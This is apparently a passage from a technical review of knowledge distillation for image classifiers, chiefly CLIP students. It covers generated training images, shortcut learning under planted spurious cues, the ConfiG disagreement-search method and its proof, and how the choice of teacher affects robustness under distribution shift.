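With feature matching, the generated images closed 86% to 91% of the remaining gap to the teacher on pets, flowers and cars, and 63% on food. The generated food images are the more likely reason food lags, because the same student reached 83.0% with real photographs of food. Popp and colleagues suggest that food lags because its test set is larger, but a larger test set only makes the measurement more precise.

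Fine-tuning on generated images with the text loss made the student worse than no fine-tuning on three of the four datasets. When fine-tuned on real images with the same loss, the student outperformed the teacher on flowers, cars and food.

Varied prompts mattered much more for the text loss than for feature matching. When the group generated the pet images from a simple template instead, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 40.7% with the text loss, but only from 87.5% to 85.9% with feature matching.

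### Coloured shapes on photographs of pets

Popp and colleagues suspected that the text loss taught the student to rely on shortcuts. To test this, they added a coloured shape to every real training photograph of a pet, using a different shape for each breed, and fine-tuned the pretrained student on these photographs.

| Accuracy, % | Feature matching | Text loss | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs, shapes matching the breed | 90.3 | 96.5 | 89.6 |
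| Test photographs, no shapes | 88.9 | 60.0 | 89.8 |
| Test photographs, shapes shuffled between breeds | 88.0 | 48.7 | 88.7 |

The student trained with the text loss clearly relied on the shapes, while the one trained with feature matching lost less than a point when the shapes were shuffled. But the first student's fall from 96.5% to 48.7% overstates the effect of shuffling, because the higher figure comes from images it had trained on. On new photographs, that student scored 11 points lower with shuffled shapes than with no shapes.

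The larger loss came earlier, on ordinary test photographs without shapes, where the same student scored 88.0% when its training images had no shapes and 60.0% when they did. Popp and colleagues describe this 28-point drop as slight, but it left the student 11 points below its score before fine-tuning. The shapes were enough to predict the labels, so the student learned less about the animals and lost some of its earlier ability to recognize them.

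Part of the damage comes from how the text loss handles repeated texts. With 256 images in a batch and 37 breeds, about seven images share each text, and for each image the loss treats the other six copies of the correct text as mismatches. A version that avoids this conflict scored 77.3% without shapes but still only 51.7% with the shapes shuffled, so the conflict doesn't explain the reliance on shapes.

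A better explanation is that the text target is the same for every photograph of a breed, so a student that recognises only the shapes can do as well on the text loss as one that recognises every breed. Feature matching gives each photograph its own target. Let ū be the teacher's average embedding for a breed. A student that uses only the shape has to give every photograph of the breed the same embedding, so its average squared error is at least

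1 − ‖ū‖²

The term ‖ū‖² is the average cosine similarity between the teacher's embeddings of two photographs of that breed. If it is 0.8, a student that uses only the shape has an error of at least 0.2, and can reduce it further only by using the rest of the picture. The student can still use the shape as well, but the shape is less useful to a pretrained student, which can already recognise many breeds.

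The experiment shows that a student trained on labels and text can learn a shortcut that feature matching avoids. It does not show that faithful imitation fails, because that student was not imitating the teacher's image encoder. The teacher scored 88.7% with shuffled shapes, so a faithful copy would also have scored well.

A second version used generated images in which each breed had its own background colour. On real photographs, the student then scored 24.3% with the text loss and 84.4% with feature matching, compared with 66.7% and 87.5% without the planted backgrounds. The colours may not have caused the whole drop, because the plain backgrounds also made the images less varied. In the experiment with simple prompts, reduced variety had already lowered the score with the text loss by 26 points.

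Adding feature matching to a text loss usually helped, but not always. With the ordinary text loss, it gave 88.0% with shuffled shapes and 81.2% after training on the coloured backgrounds. With the version of that loss that avoids the conflict, it gave 88.6% in the first case but only 35.6% in the second.

### Shortcuts in students that do imitate

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested students trained to distinguish five kinds of wading bird by copying ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A handwritten digit in one corner of the training images indicated the kind of bird, but in the test images the digit was random.

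The simplest students were trained to match only the teacher's output probabilities. The table shows their accuracy when none, half or all of the images had a digit, followed by the accuracy of SubDistill, a method by largely the same group. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, all marked | Outputs only, none marked | Outputs only, half marked | Outputs only, all marked | SubDistill, all marked |
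|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, smaller ResNet-18 | 97.2 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101, MobileNetV4 | 98.4 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 | 58.3 |

Here the students were trained to imitate a teacher that ignores the digit, but they still learned to rely on it. As in the linear example with two aligned cues, a student can match the teacher's predictions on fully marked images by using the digits alone. The soft targets did little to prevent this, probably because a teacher that is right at least 97% of the time produces targets close to the labels.

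Unmarked images helped less than one might expect. A student could still classify by the digit when there was one and by the bird otherwise, which would score about 55% on a half-marked test. The MobileNetV4 student scored 62.7%, not much higher.

SubDistill also compares the networks at four intermediate layers. At each layer it finds the directions U in the teacher's activations that matter most for the five birds, and minimises

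‖ V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T) ‖²

where a_S and a_T are the student's and teacher's activations, μ_S and μ_T are their averages, and V is a learned rotation. This gives the student many more numbers to match than five class probabilities, and the digit predicts them less well. When Chormai and colleagues replaced parts of the image to see which ones affected the predictions, SubDistill was the only method they examined whose student still relied on roughly the same regions as its teacher.

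Matching intermediate layers is not enough by itself. Three other methods that match them scored between 24% and 31% on the two harder pairs when every image was marked. All the methods also benefited from tuning on validation images with random digits, but someone unaware of the shortcut would not have such images.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) found similar evidence in medical images. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, they trained a teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut, then used it to guide a student trained on a large set with the shortcut. Matching class predictions at intermediate layers reduced shortcut learning more than matching them at the final layer alone. The teacher could even be smaller than the student, because its advantage was its cleaner training data.

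*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) argues that a student can't learn which features to avoid from imitation alone. It proposes pushing the student away from features that the teacher used early in training and relied on less later. As the linear example showed, the argument holds only where the shortcut and the real cue always agree.

### From generated to real images, and back

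Popp and colleagues also tested each student on the kind of image it had not been fine-tuned on, this time without planted shortcuts:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Feature matching, % | Text loss, % | Teacher, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pets | Real pets | 88.7 | 88.0 | 89.7 |
| Real pets | Generated pets | 91.7 | 85.6 | 93.8 |
| Generated pets | Generated pets | 94.5 | 97.9 | 93.8 |
| Generated pets | Real pets | 87.5 | 66.7 | 89.7 |

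Among students trained on generated images, the one trained with the text loss did best on generated images and by far the worst on real ones. Popp and colleagues conclude that the text loss teaches features specific to one kind of image. The drop was much smaller in the other direction, with the student trained on real photographs losing only about two points on generated images.

Feature matching also made students more resistant to image corruption. The group applied 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, at medium severity to the real test photographs. Students fine-tuned on real images scored 73.6% with feature matching and 65.3% with the text loss. Both were almost equally accurate on clean photographs, so the gap reflects a difference in robustness. Combining the two losses gave 77.7%, close to the teacher's 78.2%. Students fine-tuned on generated images scored 66.2% with feature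 matching and 40.0% with the text loss, but much of that gap was already present on clean photographs.

The results on ImageNet-Sketch are less encouraging. The students trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and the test used sketches of the same classes:

| Accuracy, % | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 86.1 | 76.3 |
| Student after web images only | 74.3 | 54.1 |
| Then real images, feature matching | 81.8 | 57.5 |
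| Then real images, text loss | 87.0 | 49.4 |
| Then generated images, feature matching | 74.0 | 56.3 |
| Then generated images, text loss | 53.2 | 34.0 |

Fine-tuning on real images with the text loss raised accuracy on photographs above the teacher's but lowered it on sketches. Feature matching improved both, but on sketches it closed only 15% of the remaining gap with real images and 10% with generated ones. Generated images did not improve accuracy on photographs. Popp and colleagues attribute this to their prompts not capturing ImageNet's greater variety, so their good results on pets, flowers and cars may not extend to broader sets of classes.

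### Why squared error worked here

Li and colleagues found that squared-error matching alone gave only 11.0% on unseen classes, about half the result from a contrastive loss between student and teacher images. Popp and colleagues also tried an image-to-image contrastive loss. For vectors of length one, it is the same as Li and colleagues' loss apart from the temperature, so the results can be compared quite directly.

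On the web images, the contrastive image loss was about 1.5 points better than feature matching on pets, cars and food. On the generated images, it was 2.6 to 10.6 points worse than feature matching but 14 to 41 points better than the text loss. Using the teacher's image embeddings mattered more than the choice between relative and absolute matching.

Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. One is the web pretraining, which used about 350 times as many images as the largest of Li and colleagues' transfer sets. Without any pretraining, their students scored 5.5% with squared error alone even on the car models they had trained on, so the novelty of the test classes can't be the only reason for the low scores. The other difference is that Popp and colleagues fine-tuned on the classes they tested. Their student needed accurate embeddings for known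 breeds, while Li and colleagues' students needed to place unfamiliar classes sensibly relative to familiar ones.

One of Popp and colleagues' results supports the first explanation. Feature matching also did poorly when they trained students from scratch on the real flower images, with only ten per class. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the pretrained student on half the breeds with each loss, then test it on the other half.

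### Newer generators and older ones

Distillation on generated images also worked for teachers other than CLIP. *UNIC* (Sarıyıldız, Weinzaepfel and colleagues, 2024) distilled four ImageNet-trained models into a ViT-Base by feature matching. The student reached 83.8% on ImageNet when distilled on real ImageNet photographs, and 81.7% when distilled only on images that Stable Diffusion generated from the class names. Across 15 other datasets, it averaged 75.1% with the photographs and 74.7% with the generated images.

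These scores understate the gap because they come from classifiers fitted to the student's features on real labelled images. When Popp and colleagues fitted such a classifier on real pet images instead of generated ones, accuracy rose by about nine points for both losses.

More realistic generators have not produced better training images. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images from 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts were class names, classifiers trained on images from newer models were less accurate on real photographs, even though those models followed prompts more closely. Each image was convincing, but the images were too similar to one another. Detailed captions helped a lot, but they described real training images, which someone who needs a generator may not have.

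Captions did little to correct fine texture. Part of that problem comes from the network inside these generators that compresses and redraws images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion XL's version of this network and trained a classifier on the results. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 69.7%, and from 51.6% to 37.1% when the classifier could use only fine detail.

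*Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the loss of variety in fast image generators to guidance, a setting that makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less. A ResNet-50 trained on images from the fast generator FLUX.2-klein scored 17.1% on real photographs of 100 ImageNet classes. The score rose to 43.8% when the group trained a small adapter to make the generator's first step imitate a slower model without guidance, but only to 20.1% when the slower model used its default guidance. When a language model wrote the prompts, the same adapter added just 2.1 points, so varied prompts can replace much of the missing variety for this generator. With another generator, SD-Turbo, the adapter still added 16.7 points.

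Both studies trained classifiers on labels, so they may overstate the problem for distillation. In Popp and colleagues' experiments, simple prompts lowered the score for feature matching by only 1.6 points, and the generator was also fast. Recent distillation work still uses older generators. *PRISM* (2025) generates images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, and uses a newer language model to vary the prompts. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion images to help CLIP retain its earlier knowledge while it learns new tasks. According to the paper, these images suit CLIP because Stable Diffusion and CLIP were trained on similar data.

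Prompts that vary the style probably improve robustness to new styles more than prompts that vary the background. *Distilling Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024) distilled CLIP without real images and compared several ways of varying the prompts. The best method searched for diverse styles, and it helped most on PACS, whose domains differ widely in style. This partly answers a question left open by Zhou and colleagues, who had tried Stable Diffusion only with a generic prompt. But if a student trains on generated cartoons, its score on cartoons no longer measures generalisation to an unseen style.

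Generated images can also supplement real ones. When Bartkowiak and colleagues added images from their adapted generators to the full ImageNet training set, accuracy rose on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but fell slightly on ImageNet. The gain under shift is therefore effective robustness, and these classifiers were trained without a teacher.

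## Generating images on which teacher and student disagree

Varied prompts produce images in many settings, but they don't target a particular student's errors. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Hein and two colleagues use those errors to decide what to generate. Their method, ConfiG, edits real images until the student no longer recognises the class but the teacher still does. A new student then trains to match the teacher on both the real and the edited images.

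### Groups missing from training

The paper's main example is a classifier that labels celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as male or female. In the 500 training images, all the women are young, blond and without glasses, and all the men are old, not blond and wearing glasses. The test set contains all 16 combinations of sex, age, hair colour and glasses. In a second dataset, SpuCo Birds, the training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and the test set also includes waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

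A student can match its teacher on such training images by using hair colour or background alone. The ConfiG paper reports that the two models agreed often on groups present in training and much less on missing ones. After plain distillation, the student correctly classified 12.5% of its worst group of bird images, while the teacher correctly classified at least 95.1% of every group. With two classes, the models agree only when both are right or both are wrong, so they agreed on at most 17.4% of that group (at most 12.5% both right and 4.9% both wrong).

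### How the search works

Let t_y(x) and f_y(x) be the probabilities that teacher and student give to the class y. The method looks for images in the region

D = { x : t_y(x) ≥ τ and f_y(x) ≤ σ }, with σ < τ

where the teacher is confident of the class and the student is not. In the first version of the paper, it has four steps:

1. Distil an auxiliary student on the real images, so that it picks up whatever shortcuts they contain.
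2. For each real image, find the noise z from which Stable Diffusion would redraw it.
3. Adjust z in five steps to increase t_y(G(z))² + (1 − f_y(G(z)))², where G(z) is the image generated from z.
4. Distil a new student on the real images together with two generated images for each.

The first term of the objective is meant to preserve the class, and the second to change whatever the student relies on. For example, an image of an old man with glasses might become one of a young blond man without them. No one has to specify that hair colour or glasses matter.

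The linear example with a shape cue and a texture cue shows why the search needs both models. The teacher has weights (2, 0) and the student has weights (1, 1). From the input (1, 1), the search can move to (1, −2), where the teacher's score is still 2 but the student's falls from 2 to −1. A student that matches the teacher on both inputs must have weights (2, 0). If the search lowered only the student's score, it would follow the student's weights and reduce shape and texture together, so the image might stop showing its class. ActGen, an earlier method that uses the student's loss but not the teacher's, sometimes changed a person's sex in this way. DAD raises the teacher's loss, which weakens the cue that the teacher uses.

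The squares in the objective may not work as intended. The paper presents them as a way to push harder on a student that starts out confident, but the derivative of (1 − f)² with respect to f is −2(1 − f). At f = 0.95 this is −0.1, a tenth the size of the derivative without the square. The group still found that squaring worked well in practice.

A later version of the paper starts the search from an image of a class other than the target. To make a waterbird, for example, it can start from a landbird over land. If the edit changes the bird and keeps the background, the result is a waterbird over land, which is a missing group. Requiring a different starting class, rather than choosing the target class at random, raised accuracy on the worst group of birds from 32.0% to 39.5%.

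### The theoretical argument

The ConfiG group also offers a proof that such images reduce the gap between the student's training and test losses. Write R_P(f) for the student's average cross-entropy on a distribution P, and let the gap be Ω = R_test(f) − R_train(f). If a share α of the training set now comes from a distribution Q of generated images, the gap becomes

Ω_aug = Ω − α [ R_Q(f) − R_train(f) ]

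The proof assumes that every generated image lies in D. It also assumes that the teacher's probabilities are within δ_t of the true ones on training, test and generated images, and that the student's are within δ_s of the teacher's on training images. With L classes, δ_t + δ_s must be below 1/L. On each generated image, the student's loss then exceeds the teacher's by at least log(τ/σ). After allowing for the other errors,

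R_Q(f) − R_train(f) ≥ Θ = log(τ/σ) − δ_s/(1/L − δ_t − δ_s) − 2 log(1/(1 − δ_t L)) − ε

where ε is the difference in unavoidable loss between training and generated images. With two classes, τ = 0.9, σ = 0.2, both errors at 0.05 and ε = 0, Θ is about 1.17. If half the training set is generated, the gap shrinks by at least 0.58.

The paper's proof supports the bound Ω_aug ≤ Ω − αΘ. The paper states a stronger conclusion, that |Ω_aug| is at most the smaller of Ω − Θ and Ω/2. This doesn't follow, because the stated conditions allow α to be close to zero, and adding almost no images leaves the gap almost unchanged.

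Even this weaker result implies little about test accuracy, because the student f is the same before and after the images are added, so its test loss has not changed. The gap shrinks only because the training set has become harder for that student. Retraining on the harder set could lower the test loss if the generated images resemble the missing groups, but the proof does not cover whether they do.

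The assumption about the teacher is also very demanding. If a two-class teacher misclassifies a clearly labelled image, its probability is off by more than 0.5, which already exceeds 1/L. CLIP, the teacher for CelebA, misclassifies a third of the images in its worst group. With 100 classes, the teacher's and student's errors would have to total less than 0.01. The method can still work when these conditions fail, but the proof does not explain why.

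### Accuracy on the missing groups

The student was a ViT-T, a transformer with about 6 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The teacher was CLIP ViT-L/14 for the faces and a fine-tuned ViT-B for the birds. The researchers chose settings using only validation images from the groups present in training, so the missing groups did not influence the tuning. Most of the students below also trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. DA-Fusion edits real images with a diffusion model, without using the student or the teacher.

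| Accuracy, % | CelebA: average over groups | CelebA: worst group | Birds: average over groups | Birds: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 94.6 | 66.7 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Labels only | 68.0 | 7.3 | 53.9 | 5.6 |
| Plain distillation | 73.7 | 15.2 | 56.9 | 12.5 |
| Distillation with CutMix | 82.2 | 38.9 | 63.9 | 29.4 |
| The same, with DA-Fusion images | 85.1 | 38.9 | 79.6 | 52.7 |
| The same, with ActGen images | 87.1 | 54.0 | 80.7 | 52.7 |
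| The same, with ConfiG images | 89.3 | 66.1 | 83.5 | 62.7 |

On the worst group of birds, plain distillation closes 8% of the gap between the labels-only student and the teacher, and ConfiG with CutMix closes 64%. DA-Fusion closes 53% without searching for disagreement, so much of the improvement does not require that search.

On CelebA, ConfiG nearly matches its teacher's score on the worst group, but that group may be very small. In three other set-ups, the worst-group score was exactly 33.3% in every run, which would be unlikely unless the group contained only a few images, perhaps three. Scores averaged across groups are probably more reliable, and on those ConfiG leads ActGen by about two to three points.

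The teacher's probabilities matter as much as the generated images do. With CutMix throughout, accuracy on the worst CelebA group was:

| | Real images only | With ConfiG images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 16.6 | 33.1 |
| Distilled from CLIP | 38.9 | 66.1 |

The combined gain is 10.7 points larger than the sum of the two separate gains, but on the average over all groups it is 2.5 points smaller than the sum, so these results don't show a general bonus from combining them. Adding a label term to the distillation loss lowered the worst-group score from 66.1% to 49.8%. This may be because some generated images no longer match their labels, whereas the teacher's probabilities change with the image.

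Two generated images per real image worked best in this experiment. The other methods still scored below ConfiG with five or ten generated images per real image, and the best of them reached 57.1% on the worst CelebA group. ConfiG also helped a ResNet-18 student, but its worst-group score was only 31.2%, compared with 28.3% using ActGen. TAB, a method that rebalances biased training data, alone raised the distilled ViT-T's worst-group score from 38.9% to 46.6%, and adding ConfiG raised it to 67.0%.

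The gains are much smaller on naturally occurring shortcuts. Spurious ImageNet tests whether a classifier can tell images of a class from images that contain only a cue associated with that class. ViT-T scored 79.5 when distilled on real images, 81.0 with ActGen and 81.5 with ConfiG.

### A fairer comparison, and cases where the advantage disappears

ConfiG takes 11.4 seconds per image on a V100, an older data-centre GPU, compared with 3.3 for ActGen and 2.1 for Stable Diffusion without guidance. At that speed, ConfiG takes about three hours to generate two images for each of 500 photographs, and would take about 11 months to do the same for all of ImageNet on one V100.

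In the later version, the group let cheaper methods generate more images, so that each method cost about the same. It also replaced CelebA with a high-quality version, CelebA-HQ, and added BAR, a set of photographs of human actions whose usual backgrounds change in the test. With two ConfiG images per photograph, the results were:

| Accuracy, % | CelebA-HQ: worst group | Birds: average over groups | Birds: worst group | BAR |
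|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 53.4 | 56.5 | 13.0 | 37.7 |
| DA-Fusion | 73.8 | 71.6 | 27.7 | 56.4 |
| Diff-Mix | 72.6 | 69.9 | 34.5 | 61.4 |
| ActGen | 84.1 | 65.0 | 25.1 | 57.3 |
| ConfiG | 87.8 | 74.6 | 46.9 | 63.1 |

ConfiG's lead over the next-best method is clearest on the birds. On CelebA-HQ and BAR, it is about the size of the variation between runs. Diff-Mix edits images of one class towards another without using the student, and it achieves nearly two-thirds of ConfiG's gain on the worst group of birds. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from mixing classes.

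A few real images of the missing groups reduce the need for ConfiG. With 750 photographs per class, a tenth of them showing birds over the unusual background, distillation on real images reached 40.0% accuracy on the worst group. ConfiG reached 59.5% and Diff-Mix 57.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

ConfiG also has no advantage when the training set contains no deliberate shortcut. With five photographs of each pet breed and one generated image per photograph, ConfiG scored 50.9%, against 71.0% for Diff-Mix with similar compute. With eight photographs per breed, both scored about 75%. Searching for the student's weaknesses is evidently less useful when the student mainly lacks ordinary examples.

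### When the teacher is wrong

The search relies on the teacher to recognise which edits preserve the class. Suppose the teacher in the linear example uses only texture, with weights (0, 2). The search will then keep the texture and change the shape, for example by moving from (1, 1) to (−2, 1). In the bird images, this means replacing a waterbird with a landbird over the same water and still treating the result as a waterbird. A student trained on such images would learn to rely on the background even more. If teacher and student use the shortcut to exactly the same extent, the search will find no disagreement.

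This was a problem on the birds. CLIP scored only 40.2% on its worst group there, below the 50% expected from guessing. The ConfiG group attributes this to the class names "waterbird" and "landbird", which mention the backgrounds. For the first version, it therefore fine-tuned another model as the teacher, using a balanced set that included the missing combinations, which it acknowledges would not be possible in practice. The 62.7% in the first table depends on that teacher. In the later version, one CLIP teacher reached 90.4% on the worst group of birds, so the problem probably lay more in the class texts than in CLIP's image encoder.

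A weaker teacher reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it. With a teacher that scored 75.7% on the worst group of CelebA-HQ, the ConfiG student reached 67.7%, compared with 56.1% for the best alternative and 38.4% for distillation on real images. On BAR, where a weaker teacher scored 59.6%, the student reached 44.6%, less than a point above the next-best method. Someone who doesn't know which groups are missing would also find it hard to check whether the teacher recognises them.

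### When the generator cannot draw the missing group

ConfiG describes two ways the search for a suitable image can fail, even with a good teacher. Sometimes the generator can't depict a class well and produces an unnatural image, which may explain the less consistent gains on BAR. At other times, the teacher and student both start out so certain or so uncertain that the objective gives the search little direction. ConfiG repeats unsuccessful searches up to three times with a faster one-step generator, but doing this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 would take too much compute.

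Even after the search, the auxiliary student agreed with the teacher on 20% of the generated images for CelebA-HQ and BAR, and on 38% for the birds. These rates are far lower than for other methods, but disagreement alone does not make an image useful. On the birds, agreement was 76% for images from GIF, which perturbs the generator's internal representation at random, and 91% for images from Diff-Mix. Yet students trained with Diff-Mix scored 34.5% on the worst group, compared with 26.2% for those trained with GIF. The two models may disagree on an image because it shows a missing combination or because it is a poor picture, and the objective does not distinguish between these cases.

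### Other ways to choose by disagreement

Disagreement can also be used to select existing images. The data selection described earlier favours image-caption pairs on which a large reference model has low loss and the student has high loss. If the reference model gives the correct caption probability p and the student gives it q, their losses differ by log(p/q), which ConfiG's proof bounds by log(τ/σ). Udandarao and colleagues found that selecting by this difference improved more with larger reference models than selecting by the reference model's loss alone. Selecting images avoids unnatural pictures and takes much less compute per image than generating them, but it cannot supply a group that the collection lacks.

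*TabKD* (2026) applies a similar idea to tabular data. It rewards a generator for producing inputs with high KL divergence between teacher and student, and adds a term that encourages varied combinations of features. According to the paper, the divergence favours inputs near the teacher's decision boundary, whereas ConfiG looks for images to which the teacher assigns high confidence.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation, which consults the teacher only after making the image. A generator edits an image until the student's prediction changes. The teacher then judges whether the true class changed too, and the image is added to the training set with the appropriate label. ("Clever Hans" means reliance on shortcuts, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's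 cues.) The teacher can be a person, which helps when no model is trustworthy on the missing groups.

According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), this tends to produce the right images because a biased student often changes its answer when only the shortcut changes. The edited image then keeps its class but belongs to an under-represented group. Speed may become less of an obstacle, as *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports making such images up to 2,000 times faster, without training a generator for the task.

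### Restricting features without adding images

*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, by Raza, Tariq and Son, leaves the transfer set alone and restricts the features the student may use. Networks often learn textures and backgrounds before they learn more reliable features. The method therefore saves a copy of the teacher 15% of the way through its training and compares it with the finished teacher:

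Δh(x) = h_early(x) − h_final(x)

where h is the vector of features just before the output layer. It averages the matrix Δh Δhᵀ over a batch and takes the four directions in which the features changed most. One loss penalises the student if more than a tenth of the length of its feature vector lies along these directions. Another pulls the student's features towards the final teacher's and pushes them away from the early teacher's. Ordinary losses on labels and soft targets complete the objective.

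The four directions need not be shortcuts. Multiplying Δh by itself removes its sign, so a feature that the teacher learned late counts as much as one it dropped. If an image's shape and texture features go from (1, 2) to (3, 1), then Δh is (−2, 1), and the penalty falls mostly on shape. The paper's theorem excludes this case by assuming that shortcut features change more than useful ones. Some measurements support this assumption. In one teacher, the share of the features lying along the chosen directions fell by about half between the early copy and the end of training. But if a shortcut predicts the label perfectly, training puts little pressure on the teacher to drop it, and the comparison may miss it.

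Raza and colleagues tested 13 pairs of ordinary image classifiers. Their method had the highest clean accuracy on ten pairs and beat plain distillation on 12. Among pairs with different architectures, its largest gain over plain distillation was 1.3 points. The robustness gains were smaller. Compared with plain distillation, the method lowered the mean corruption error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 0.2 to 0.8 points on five of six pairs and raised it by 0.5 points on the sixth. On images with altered textures, a student scored 49.1% with the method and 48.1% with plain distillation.

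It is also unclear how much the early teacher contributes. Raza and colleagues present a comparison in which other images replace the early teacher in the contrastive loss, but its scores are the same as plain distillation's, and the table gives plain distillation's loss for it. A better comparison is with CRD, a contrastive method that uses only the final teacher. On the five pairs with different architectures, the gain over CRD was 0.2 to 0.6 points.

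When the student had about a sixth of its teacher's parameters, the method scored 73.1%, slightly below the 73.3% from plain distillation. Raza and colleagues suggest that very small students may need some of the simple cues that the method suppresses, which would be a concern when compressing CLIP much further. The method also needs a copy of the teacher from early in its training. When they instead used a finished teacher that had been briefly fine-tuned at a high learning rate, the student scored 80.18%, no better than the 80.22% from plain distillation.

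## How the choice of teacher and starting weights changes the result

In several experiments, a more robust teacher did not always produce a more robust student, although it should if students get their robustness from their teachers. For example, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the same CLIP student with two teachers, and the more robust teacher produced the less robust student on two of four shifted test sets (*Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization*).

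### Dual-Head Optimization

Dual-Head Optimization (DHO) is a method for datasets in which few images have labels. In these experiments, 1% or 10% of ImageNet's training images had labels, and the student learned from the rest using only the teacher's probabilities.

The label and the teacher can pull a student in opposite directions. Suppose CLIP gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and the student currently gives it 0.7. The label loss then pushes the student's probability up, and the distillation loss pushes it down. More generally, let y be the label, p the teacher's probabilities and q the student's. The gradients of the two losses on the output layer have an inner product proportional to

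(q − y) · (q − p) = ‖q − (y + p)/2‖² − ‖y − p‖²/4

This is negative, meaning the losses conflict, whenever q lies inside the sphere whose diameter runs from y to p. The sphere is large when the teacher strongly disagrees with the label, as a zero-shot teacher often does.

DHO avoids the conflict in the output layer by giving the student two output layers on the same features. It trains one only on labels and the other only on the teacher's probabilities, then takes a weighted average of their predictions. With a tenth of the labels, this raised a ViT-B/16 student's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% with a single output layer to 82.8%.

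For the tests under distribution shift, the student was OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, which started from CLIP's weights, all of them trainable. The two teachers were OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN's filtered web data. The ViT-H/14 has 632 million parameters, about twice as many as the ViT-L/14.

| Accuracy, % | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 75.3 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 86.5 | 74.6 |
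| DFN ViT-H/14, zero-shot | 83.6 | 77.2 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 77.4 |
| Student before training | 66.7 | 60.8 | 46.2 | 74.0 | 47.0 |
| ViT-L/14 teacher, 1% of labels | 78.7 | 70.1 | 48.0 | 70.9 | 41.1 |
| ViT-L/14 teacher, 10% of labels | 80.8 | 71.3 | 47.4 | 71.7 | 41.4 |
| ViT-H/14 teacher, 1% of labels | 81.6 | 72.6 | 50.6 | 65.5 | 35.6 |
| ViT-H/14 teacher, 10% of labels | 82.8 | 73.6 | 50.7 | 67.7 | 37.8 |

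The DFN teacher scores higher than the smaller teacher on every test set. Its students also score higher on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and sketches, but roughly four to five points lower on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Averaged over the four shifted sets, they trail the smaller teacher's students by only 0.5 points with 10% of the labels and 1.4 points with 1%.

Every student also lost accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A compared with the untrained CLIP model. The table probably understates the loss on ImageNet-R. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists a higher accuracy for the same untrained model, 77.7%, perhaps because of better class texts. The student with the ViT-L/14 teacher and 10% of the labels lost six points relative to that figure, instead of 2.3.

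### Does a shared training background help?

Kang and colleagues suggest that ViT-L/14 was the better teacher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A because OpenAI trained it and the student in the same way. This shared background could be a real advantage that a much stronger teacher outweighs, which would explain why the DFN teacher's students did better on sketches. The DFN teacher led ViT-L/14 by 12.5 points on sketches, but by only 5.8 on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-A. Its students did better on the three test sets where it led by more than eight points, and worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

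However, any other handicap of the DFN teacher would produce the same pattern, and the two teachers differ in size and input resolution as well as training data. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because a student that couldn't imitate a larger teacher should also do worse on ImageNet, and this student did better.

I put more weight on a simpler possibility, that the DFN teacher moved the student further from its starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no teacher, also lowers CLIP's accuracy on renditions, by an amount that depends on the recipe. For this CLIP model, Morelli and colleagues list 71.3% on ImageNet-R and 44.5% on ImageNet-A after ordinary fine-tuning, while *The Geometry of Robustness* gives 65.6% and 36.6%. These differences are at least as large as those between the two teachers. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not report how far the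 students had moved.

A better test would use two teachers of the same size and resolution, one from OpenAI and one trained on DFN data, and two students whose starting weights come from the same two sources. If a shared source helps, each student should do better with the teacher from its own source.

### A reversal with ResNet-34

Zhou and colleagues also compared teachers, using students that did not start from CLIP's weights. Besides ViT-L/14, they tried CLIP-RN101, a less robust CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder. For the small ResNet-34, the better teacher on ImageNet-R depended on whether the transfer set included DAD's adversarial images:

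| ResNet-34, accuracy in % | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | 66.5 | 54.7 | 32.4 | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Original images, CLIP-RN101 | 72.4 | 61.2 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 3.9 |
| Original images, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.5 | 63.2 | 41.2 | 28.5 | 3.6 |
| With DAD images, CLIP-RN101 | 65.4 | 53.5 | 42.5 | 26.3 | 2.5 |
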